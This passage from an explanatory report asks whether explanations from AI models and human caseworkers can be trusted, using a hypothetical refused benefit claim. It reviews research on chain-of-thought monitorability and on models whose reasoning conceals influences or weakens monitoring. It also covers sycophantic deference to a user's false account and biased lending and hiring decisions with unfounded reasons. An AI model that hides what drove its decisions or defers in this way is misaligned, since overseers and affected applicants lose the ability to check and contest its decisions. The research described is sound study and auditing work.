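Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that hint tests count omissions as misreporting. A chain of thought condenses a very large calculation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. When the researchers let models write more, the rate at which models mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it. Suppose the old note makes the model examine Nadia's bank statement more closely, and that examination leads to the refusal. If the chain describes the examination but not the note, it is accurate but incomplete, and a hint test would count it as a failure.

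Barez and colleagues mention this criticism and reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. For a challenge, what the chain omits matters more. Nadia loses nothing if the model leaves out that 7,400 is larger than 6,000, but she loses her best ground for complaint if it leaves out that the note made it suspicious, even if every sentence in the chain is true. I therefore think Zaman and Srivastava's point defends the models' accuracy well but their usefulness to her only weakly.

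Other defenders of the chain of thought point out that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, just as most people need paper for long multiplication. On such problems the chain is part of the calculation, so it can't be a justification the model adds afterwards. Barez and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

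A model's need to write before answering doesn't prove that its words mean what they appear to mean. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that suitably trained models could solve problems they had previously failed if they first produced a string of meaningless dots. Each extra token gives a model more computation, whatever the token is. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may come from that computation rather than from the reasoning written in the chain.

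### A score for what the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's researchers have largely stopped asking whether a chain of thought is completely faithful. Guan and colleagues think that standard is too strict and may be impossible to measure. For example, if a model doing long multiplication skips the line "2 × 2 = 4", its chain of thought is incomplete, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow it.

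They ask instead about monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually a second model. It reads the first model's chain of thought and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. OpenAI uses three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers plant something like a hint, and the monitor has to detect its influence.
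- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a score for these tests:

monitorability score = true positive rate × true negative rate

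The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. Suppose the old note swayed 100 of the council's decisions and made no difference to another 100. If the monitor flags 90 of the first group and clears 80 of the second, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. (For hint tests, the researchers also adjust for answers that the model would have given without the hint.)

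A model could get a high disclosure rate by mentioning every document in every chain, but that wouldn't earn it a high score on this measure, because a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance. The score also depends on the monitor, since a more capable one can infer more from the same text.

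In December 2025, OpenAI applied 13 such evaluations to its own models and a few others. It found that most of the models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. Longer chains of thought revealed more, and a monitor that read the chain did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. On a task about sycophancy, however, the chains revealed very little, which should worry anyone who plans to let a model hear appeals.

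OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" This helped the monitor mainly when it could read the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. Nadia would normally get only the reply, because developers may withhold the chain of thought.

### What changed in 2026

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* was fairly optimistic. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an earlier position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and elsewhere, had warned that monitoring chains of thought was promising but might be fragile and might not last.

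The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had lower monitorability scores than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. The main reason was that Astra wrote less. Its chains were sometimes almost empty and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed.

In a few tests, the gap didn't close. One of them planted a patient's opinion in health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023 in far less capable models.

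Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the planted influence more often than Sol's did, both in the test with patients' opinions and in another built on science questions. OpenAI counts this as a real improvement in faithfulness. It matters to Nadia because she receives the final answer, not the chain. But some of Astra's other gains on final answers came from quirks of the tests, and a monitor that could see everything still did worse with Astra overall. That monitor was Sol, which may do better at reading its own style of reasoning, though OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

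Astra can also solve harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. For the system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested this with competition mathematics problems, rating each by how long it would take a strong student. Astra solved half of the problems rated at about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that success rate on problems rated at under 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's later findings, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for the models tested before it.

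The institute also found that Astra writes in a compressed style. Readers can generally follow it, but more of its phrases lack a clear meaning than in earlier models' writing.

This probably applies to more than one model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Developers have strong reasons to keep improving pre-training, so this ability is likely to keep growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, based on the institute's own tests, that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

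The trend weakens the argument that a chain of thought must be genuine because the model needs it. That argument now applies only to problems too hard for a model to solve without writing, and Nadia's claim was never one of them. Subtracting £2,000 from £7,400 and comparing the result with £6,000 takes a student a few seconds. A model like Astra could decide her claim before writing a word, so a tidy chain of thought in her file would be weak evidence of what decided it. Long hardship cases with conflicting evidence may still require written reasoning, but it is hard to say for how much longer.

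## What happens when people and models take the same test?

The shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings and the models that never mentioned a planted hint both gave unfaithful explanations. But they took different tests, so we can't tell which did worse. Two kinds of experiment allow a closer comparison. In one, people or models report how much each feature influenced their choices. In the other, someone misleads them about what they chose.

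### People choosing homes and films

Morris and colleagues analysed the choices of 723 Americans, who picked between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it afterwards.

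The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reported weights differed from the fitted ones by an average of about 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which makes it easy to score high. Only 15% of those choosing films did this. Without these people, the averages fall only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The researchers also counted only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, in case people were mainly getting credit for knowing what they had ignored. The averages were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films.

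People were worse at reporting the method they had used to choose. Someone might weigh everything up or use shortcuts. They might decide on one attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts combine to give six possible methods. Only 35% and 36% of the people choosing homes, and 47% of those choosing films, correctly reported theirs. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

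Someone challenging a decision may need to know how the decision-maker combines the factors, as well as how much each one counts. Suppose a caseworker correctly says that rent arrears matter most when she awards hardship grants. An applicant with small arrears could still win a grant by proving that their income is very low if the caseworker weighs all the factors together, but not if she looks only at arrears.

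These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. The group's average forecast for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

To test whether deciders knew anything an outsider couldn't work out, the researchers also analysed reports from 421 observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices made by one decider, then reported the weights the decider seemed to have used, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the deciders' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The deciders therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard of reporting influences more accurately than an informed outsider.

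Deciders might owe this advantage to what they already know about themselves rather than to introspection. For example, a decider may remember choosing a flat last year or know that she has always hated small rooms. Morris and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains much, because people with more experience of renting homes or watching films were no more accurate.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither a questionnaire about self-insight nor a reasoning test reliably predicted who would do well, so Nadia couldn't judge caseworkers' self-awareness by how self-aware they seemed.

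### Models with invented preferences

The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues has a similar design, partly because Adam Morris worked on both. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the existing models further, on 5,000 choices by Macbeth and the other fictional characters. The characters' preferences were random, so one might prefer a small condo with low ceilings. The training text never included the weights behind these preferences.

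The models learned the preferences well. When they made new choices for the characters, the fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Their reports of the weights were less accurate, correlating with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, scored only 0.10 and −0.01 when asked for the same weights, so general knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain the accuracy of the reports.

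The researchers then trained the models to report their weights by giving them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

This training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For example, they asked the models to choose cereals for Jean Valjean, who was not in the earlier training, so the models had to use their own ideas about what he would like. The models' reports of the weights behind these choices improved from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

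A council might accidentally do something similar by training a model on several thousand past hardship decisions. The model would learn weights that nobody had written down, and this experiment suggests that it could report them approximately.

"Roughly" is important here, because the score gives a lot of credit for knowing the direction of a preference. The intended weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100. A model that reported every liking as 100 and every dislike as −100 would score about 0.87 against such weights without knowing how strong any of them was. If it got the direction right only four times in five, it would still score about 0.5. (Morris and colleagues also counted direction, so people's scores may include some of this credit.)

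### Are people ahead?

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people, and conclude that the two are similarly accurate. But the 0.80 is an average of separate correlations, while the models' scores are pooled. Morris and colleagues also report a pooled result, which is lower:

| Who reported the weights | Average of separate correlations | Pooled result |
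|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (two studies) | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | Not reported | 0.54, then 0.74 after training on reports |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | Not reported | 0.50, then 0.75 after training on reports |
| GPT-4o, its own preferences | Not reported | 0.46, then 0.71 after training on reports |
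| GPT-4o-mini, its own preferences | Not reported | 0.40, then 0.70 after training on reports |

Before the models were taught to report their weights, they did about as well on the pooled measure as people choosing films, and worse than people choosing homes. After that training, they matched the best human result. The match is approximate because the human figures come from a regression that also allows for differences between people and between attributes. The people had no comparable training, so the table can't show how accurate they might become with practice.

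Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) also tested people, in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, and found lower scores, which are easy to misread. Participants made 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes. The correlation between the weights they stated and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.54 for homes in the first study, 0.48 to 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners in the second, and 0.39 for songs in the third.

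These scores look similar to GPT-4o's before its training on reports. But simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly scored only 0.59 to 0.65. The real participants' stated weights also predicted about 82% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing. So people who score 0.5 in this experiment give quite useful reports, and their scores can't be ranked against GPT-4o's.

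It also matters where the preferences came from. People had years to learn what they want in a home, while the models had to report preferences they had just acquired from examples. The models' own preferences are a closer match to the human case, and on those, people have a clearer lead over models that weren't trained on reports.

However, those preferences are easier to guess than random ones. A model might use common sense to decide which cereal Valjean would like, then use the same common sense to say what mattered in the choice. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this is why most of the models they tested could describe their preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. Random preferences avoid this problem but make the task less like anything people do.

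### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but in October 2026 Atkinson and colleagues published a version of the experiment with several sizes of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma-4. They trained the models only on choices, not on reports.

The largest Qwen3 model learned to make choices that fit its intended preferences before it could describe those preferences accurately. Partway through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With more training on choices, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The 0.83 is an average of separate correlations, one for each character, so it can be compared with the 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes. But it covers five attributes per character, while the people had nine, and the researchers had chosen the training settings partly because those settings produced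 accurate reports.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but two of them ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers don't know why. Some of the Gemma-4 training runs that produced good choices scored at least 0.8 for the model's reports, and the rest scored 0.3 or less. A council therefore couldn't infer from a model's good decisions that it describes its weights accurately.

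In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested four LLMs (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B) on their own preferences, without fine-tuning. Each LLM had to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. For example, one drug might be more effective and the other safer. Freedman and Toni used a statistical model of each LLM's earlier choices to estimate which attribute best explained its choice. The LLMs named that attribute 61% of the time.

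Averaged across the three topics, GPT-5-mini was right 78% of the time when it reasoned before answering, while the reasoning version of Ministral was right 44%. Reasoning first did not improve Ministral's reports, though it improved those of the other three models.

The researchers also gave the same options to a fresh copy of each model and asked it to rate how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. Its top-rated attribute was also correct about 61% of the time. On average, having just made the choice gave a model no advantage in explaining it, whereas Morris and colleagues' deciders did have an advantage over their observers. The two results aren't equivalent, though, because a fresh copy has all the original model's tendencies, while a human observer is a different person from the decider.

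None of these experiments includes a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so they are only weak evidence about the best models now available.

### Knowing a habit and knowing a decision

An accurate report of attribute weights may not come from observing one's own decision process. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires that the report depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input alone, and that the model represent those states as its own rather than simply react to them. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The program could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

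They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the models might be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the model to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspection.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that their models' reports and choices had a common cause by measuring which parts of the fine-tuned additions to the model mattered for reporting and for choosing. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that reported inaccurately, where 1 would mean that the patterns had the same form. The groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are inaccurate. The researchers also allow that some models may reach accurate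 reports by a separate route, in which case the reports would be confabulations that happen to be correct.

Stored self-knowledge could still help someone challenge a policy. If the council's model reported that household size had no weight in its hardship decisions, and the rules required it to count, an applicant would have a good argument. But a report of weights, whether from a model or a person, would not show Nadia whether the old note influenced her refusal.

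Both experiments also labelled every attribute. A caseworker's file has no row marked "old refusal" with a score beside it, and she may not want to admit that the note influenced her. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate when attributes are less explicit, and in social choices, where they may prefer not to know their own biases.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI answers, such as being factual, and then rated real answers. People who valued a quality tended to prefer models that others considered strong on it, but they didn't prefer answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Features that nobody had asked them about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with their ratings.

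The text measures may have been poor. But a caseworker could likewise say sincerely that she values credible evidence, while in practice favouring applicants who send typed letters. Her report would be true but incomplete, and it would be little help to an applicant whose handwritten letter had counted against him.

### Swapping the choice

The second kind of experiment adapts the trick in which Johansson and colleagues handed people a photograph they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried it on 50 online workers who were comparing pairs of AI answers, a common way to collect the ratings that developers use to train models. Each worker compared 20 pairs. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed workers the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons.

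The workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. One worker had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker saw an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Only 21% of the explanations for swapped choices drew on the answer displayed on the page, while 34.5% drew on the answer the worker had really chosen and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. These proportions are approximate because language models did the initial sorting. The workers who drew on their real choice may have remembered their reasons without noticing that the displayed answer had changed, or they may have barely read the page.

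An explanation like that could help Nadia. If a clerical error had turned a grant into a refusal, the caseworker might mention in the refusal letter that £2,000 of the savings was exempt, and Nadia could point to the contradiction.

The 9% also measures how often people objected, which may be less often than they noticed. Eleven workers reported at least one swap at the time and another nine described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% of the group showed some awareness. This fits the pupil study, in which many people noticed a swap and said nothing. Wu argues that whether a silent worker noticed doesn't matter to a company collecting ratings, because it gets the same wrong data either way. It matters more to Nadia, because someone who had noticed might tell the truth if asked directly.

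### Reading the transcript

Wu then gave a version of the test to fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

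The best models' 1.5% isn't directly comparable with the 91% of swaps that people let pass, because the models' original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. The workers saw only the swapped answer, with no record of their original choice and no chance to compare the pair again.

In another version, the models first gave only the letter of the option they chose, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept it, while six rejected it almost every time in both versions.

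The letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed to object. Wu concludes that some models were only comparing the new claim with their earlier text, which is easier when that text includes a paragraph of reasons. Deference could also explain the result, since a model that has given no argument has less to contradict when it accepts a user's wrong description of its choice. Wu's separate test of how models respond to pressure suggests that they often give way to users.

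Some models caught nearly every false account, but this didn't show self-knowledge, because anyone who read the conversation could have corrected the experimenter. The models didn't need inside information, just as the feverish person in Song and colleagues' example doesn't need it to read a thermometer.

A fairer comparison would give the workers a copy of their original choice, or take the first answer away from the models. Wu's models always had at least the letter of their first answer. Without that letter or any other record, a model would have to compare the two answers again, and it might object only because it now chose the other one.

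For a challenger, though, a transcript can be as useful as a memory. Suppose the model decided to grant Nadia's claim but the council's software recorded a refusal. If asked to defend the refusal with the original answer in view, most of the models in Wu's experiment would probably point out the mistake, whereas a caseworker with no record of her decision might well defend the refusal.

The transcript contains the decision and the written reasons, but it may not reveal that the old note influenced them. Nadia's adviser could read the transcript without the model's help, if the council kept it and let her see it. The council could give the caseworker much the same protection by having her record "grant" and a few lines of reasons before the system produces a letter, then displaying that record whenever someone asks her to explain the decision.

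## What can be checked without trusting the explanation?

Even if the transcript and the model's explanations don't mention the old note, Nadia's adviser can test for its influence by running her file many times with the note and many times without it. Researchers use the same counterfactual test with planted hints, but the adviser doesn't need an explanation from the model to run it.

### Eight hundred decisions on one file

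Suppose, to invent some figures, that he gets 400 runs of each version. The model refuses 240 times (60%) with the note and 200 times (50%) without it. Some of that ten-point difference could be luck. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if he repeated the whole test:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The difference is therefore nearly three standard errors. If the note had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one test in 200. The true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 17 points. With only 30 runs of each version, the standard error would be nearly 13 points, and a ten-point gap would be very weak evidence of an effect.

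The adviser can now say that the note makes a refusal more likely in Nadia's own case, but not that it caused the refusal she received. If the note never helps an applicant, it accounts for about 10 of every 60 refusals, and the test can't show whether hers was one of them. The increased chance of refusal is probably enough to justify a review.

The 50% may be more useful to her. Only one answer on her file can be right, as with the bank's ten disagreeing models, so a model that gives each answer half the time is wrong half the time.

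The adviser also has to count the facts he tests. If he tried 20 irrelevant facts and reported every difference of more than two standard errors, he should expect about one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Nadia's result would pass if he had tested 11 facts, but not if he had tested 20.

Some software can be checked with far fewer runs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a way to audit systems that score job applicants, using two queries per decision. One query uses the original application, and the other uses a version that neutralises details that could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. If the outcome changes, the auditor has a concrete example of those details influencing a decision. Two queries are enough only if the software always gives the same application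 the same score. Like the adviser's test, the audit misses any influence that nobody thought to check.

### Matched applicants and human deciders

The caseworker would remember Nadia's file, and few councils employ the 800 caseworkers needed to give each version to 400 different people.

In *Illiberal Norms, Media Reporting, and Bureaucratic Discrimination*, the German researchers Rueß, Schneider and Vogler (2025) describe an experiment on roughly that scale, in which they surveyed 1,400 welfare caseworkers. According to Zeppelin University's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies* (2025), the caseworkers came from 60 job centres and made decisions about pairs of applicants for unemployment benefit. Caseworkers discriminated more against Romanian applicants in regions with stronger anti-immigrant sentiment. This is close to Nadia's situation, but the caseworkers knew they were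 answering a survey, and a regional pattern can't show why a particular Romanian applicant was refused.

In a paired-application experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real jobs, and the employers don't know they are being studied. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 applications to 108 big companies between 2019 and 2021, usually in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They report that a Black name reduced the chance that the employer would make contact by 2.1 percentage points.

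Companies varied widely around this average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named and graded 97 of the companies.

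Even so, the experiment can't explain why a particular applicant was rejected. The researchers randomly varied applicants' education and work history too, so two applicants for the same job differed in more than their names. These differences average out over thousands of applications but not within one pair. The researchers also spread each company's vacancies across different counties, partly so that the same manager would rarely handle more than one. That makes sense for grading a company, but it means the results provide almost no evidence about any one manager.

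### Auditing decisions that people have already made

A statistical audit uses past decisions. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may pat down, or "frisk", someone they believe is armed. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

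To test whether risk could justify that gap, the researchers used the 2008 and 2009 stops to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, given what the officer had recorded. They then compared people with equal estimated risk in the later stops. At the same estimated risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, by a margin of about 15 percentage points.

A more common method, which adjusts for everything the officers wrote down, gives a gap of only 3 to 4 points. The gap is this small partly because the method treats entries such as "furtive movements" as legitimate reasons for a frisk, although they predict weapons poorly and officers recorded them at different rates for different groups. A council could make the same mistake. If the old note leads caseworkers to write "credibility concerns" on a file, an audit that adjusts for that entry will hide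 much of the note's effect.

The risk estimates are imperfect, because officers saw things they didn't record and nobody knows which of the people they didn't frisk were armed. Jung and colleagues calculate that large gaps would remain even if the estimates were off by half of the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. This is strong evidence about the policy, but a man frisked in 2010 couldn't use it to show that the officer would have let a white man go.

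### Putting models through the employers' experiment

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the employer experiment for 14 language models, using names from the same lists. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the employers' average. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

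Because the candidates in each pair were identical except for their names, the researchers could also identify individual decisions that changed with the name. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only one of the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443.

A preference for white names can't explain those 443, so they must have another cause, such as a quirk about one particular name or variation between runs. Some of the 953 could have the same causes. A rejected candidate therefore couldn't show that race had made the difference from one changed decision, and would need repeated runs with several names of each kind.

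Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, applied the method to lending and checked the models' reasons as well as their decisions. They took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's statistics and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

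Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood copies. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic areas of New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from those areas, it gave the catch-all reason "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies.

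Another model, adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for applicants from some minority areas, although the files contained no credit history. A reader can see that this reason has no basis in the file without looking inside the model. The test can therefore expose a bad explanation as well as a biased decision. The reason "other" is particularly bad because it gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

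The researchers also tried telling the models to be fair. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised another model's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling the models to act as fair-lending examiners increased the gap for both Llama models. If Nadia's council promises that it has told its model to disregard old refusals, the adviser should ask for the test runs that show the instruction worked.

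These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The files lacked credit scores and savings, so the models had little besides the neighbourhood to go on, and the researchers didn't use the chat format the models were trained on. Larger models have also done better in a different test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They varied the applicants' names and found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. Names are a weaker signal than a neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the two results don't contradict each other.

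### Are algorithms easier to catch?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the legal case for this kind of testing in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They start from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated, since an employer can nearly always offer a respectable reason for rejecting someone and may sincerely believe it.

"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" divides an algorithmic decision into two parts. The "screener" is the finished algorithm that assesses applicants. The "trainer" is the process that produces it, in which people choose the outcome to predict, the examples to learn from and the information to include. These choices can leave records that a court could examine. Anyone who has the screener can also run it on a different applicant to see what it would have decided, without relying on a decision-maker's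 honesty or memory.

The argument holds only if organisations keep the data and the models and let others examine them. If the council deletes the model version that produced Nadia's refusal, or won't let anyone run it, she loses this advantage and has no caseworker to question either.

Agarwal and colleagues could run their audit because anyone can download the four models they tested and American law makes lenders report their mortgage decisions. They didn't test the larger commercial systems that lenders are more likely to use, partly because they lacked access.

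Half of the argument also applies less well to language models. Kleinberg and his co-authors had in mind an algorithm that an organisation trains for one purpose, such as predicting which applicants will perform well. Nadia's council probably bought a general model that a developer trained on an enormous amount of text, with no record of anyone choosing how to treat old refusals. Examining the trainer would therefore be hopeless for her, though running the screener would still work.

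Auditing people also depends on records. Jung and colleagues could study the New York stops only because officers had to complete a standard form after each one. If caseworkers had to record every fact they relied on, a council could audit them in much the same way, though it still couldn't rerun Nadia's claim.

### How a rerun can mislead

The adviser can't fully remove the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that at temperature zero, verdicts still flipped between identical runs at a rate of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, the rate was 50%. Some models don't use the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation, which says that setting the temperature for its reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. *M-GATE*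 (2026) adds that when a developer hosts the model, the tester can't control the hardware or how the system groups requests. It also says that results vary most for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

He should use the same settings the council used. If that means temperature zero, he will learn little more from 400 nearly identical answers than from a handful. He would learn more by rewording the file in many equivalent ways and running each version with and without the note.

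Wording and layout can affect a model's answer more than the fact he is testing. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They asked each model the same questions about social groups twice, swapping the first two answers the second time. Depending on the model, the swap changed between 0% and 72.6% of its choices. A council might therefore get different results if it asks its model "refuse or grant?" instead of "grant or refuse?".

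Deleting the note also makes the file shorter, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that edits that make a text look unnatural can cause odd behaviour, including a refusal to answer. The adviser needs a control, such as replacing the note with an equally long one about something harmless, like Nadia's preference for letters over email. If the harmless note also raises the refusal rate by ten points, the content of the old note isn't the problem.

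Showing the model both versions at once would also be a mistake. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical apart from one detail, the models tied them every time, whether the detail was the applicant's race or a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Researchers can't tell whether the models tied the applications because they recognised the test or because the applications were equal. Running each version separately avoids the problem, provided each file looks like an ordinary claim.

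The test must also use the model that made the decision. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. If the developer has withdrawn the version that refused Nadia, finding no bias in its successor doesn't show whether bias affected her refusal. A council that uses an open model can keep a copy for later testing.

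### Who holds the evidence?

To run the test properly, the adviser needs Nadia's file as the model received it, the council's instructions, the settings and the exact model version. Nadia has at most the file. Even where the law entitles her to information about the decision, that doesn't let her run the system 800 times. In practice, she needs the council, a regulator or a court-appointed expert to run the test for her.

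The chain of thought would be useful too, since it might suggest which facts to vary. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared what developers disclosed in documentation dated 22 May 2026:

| Developer | What a customer's software could receive |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary of the reasoning, never the full text |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Only a coded signature, although its own console displayed the reasoning |
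| Anthropic | The reasoning, a summary or only a signature, depending on the setting |

The customer here is the council or its supplier, so Nadia gets only what they choose to pass on. A summary must also be checked, because it can omit the note even if the full reasoning mentioned it. A signature contains nothing she can read. Developers can change these policies with any new model, so the council should record what its version returned on the day of the decision.

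The developer's logs may not last until an appeal. Ansari reports that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and let approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google's equivalent period was 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Developers keep these logs to catch misuse, and that purpose doesn't require sharing them with someone who was refused housing support.

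Nadia also can't easily verify what she does receive. None of the developers Ansari reviewed issues a certificate that ties an answer to the exact input and model that produced it. If the council gives her a file and says it was the model's input, she has to trust the council, unless it stored the record somewhere it couldn't later alter.

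## Do sound objections change decisions?

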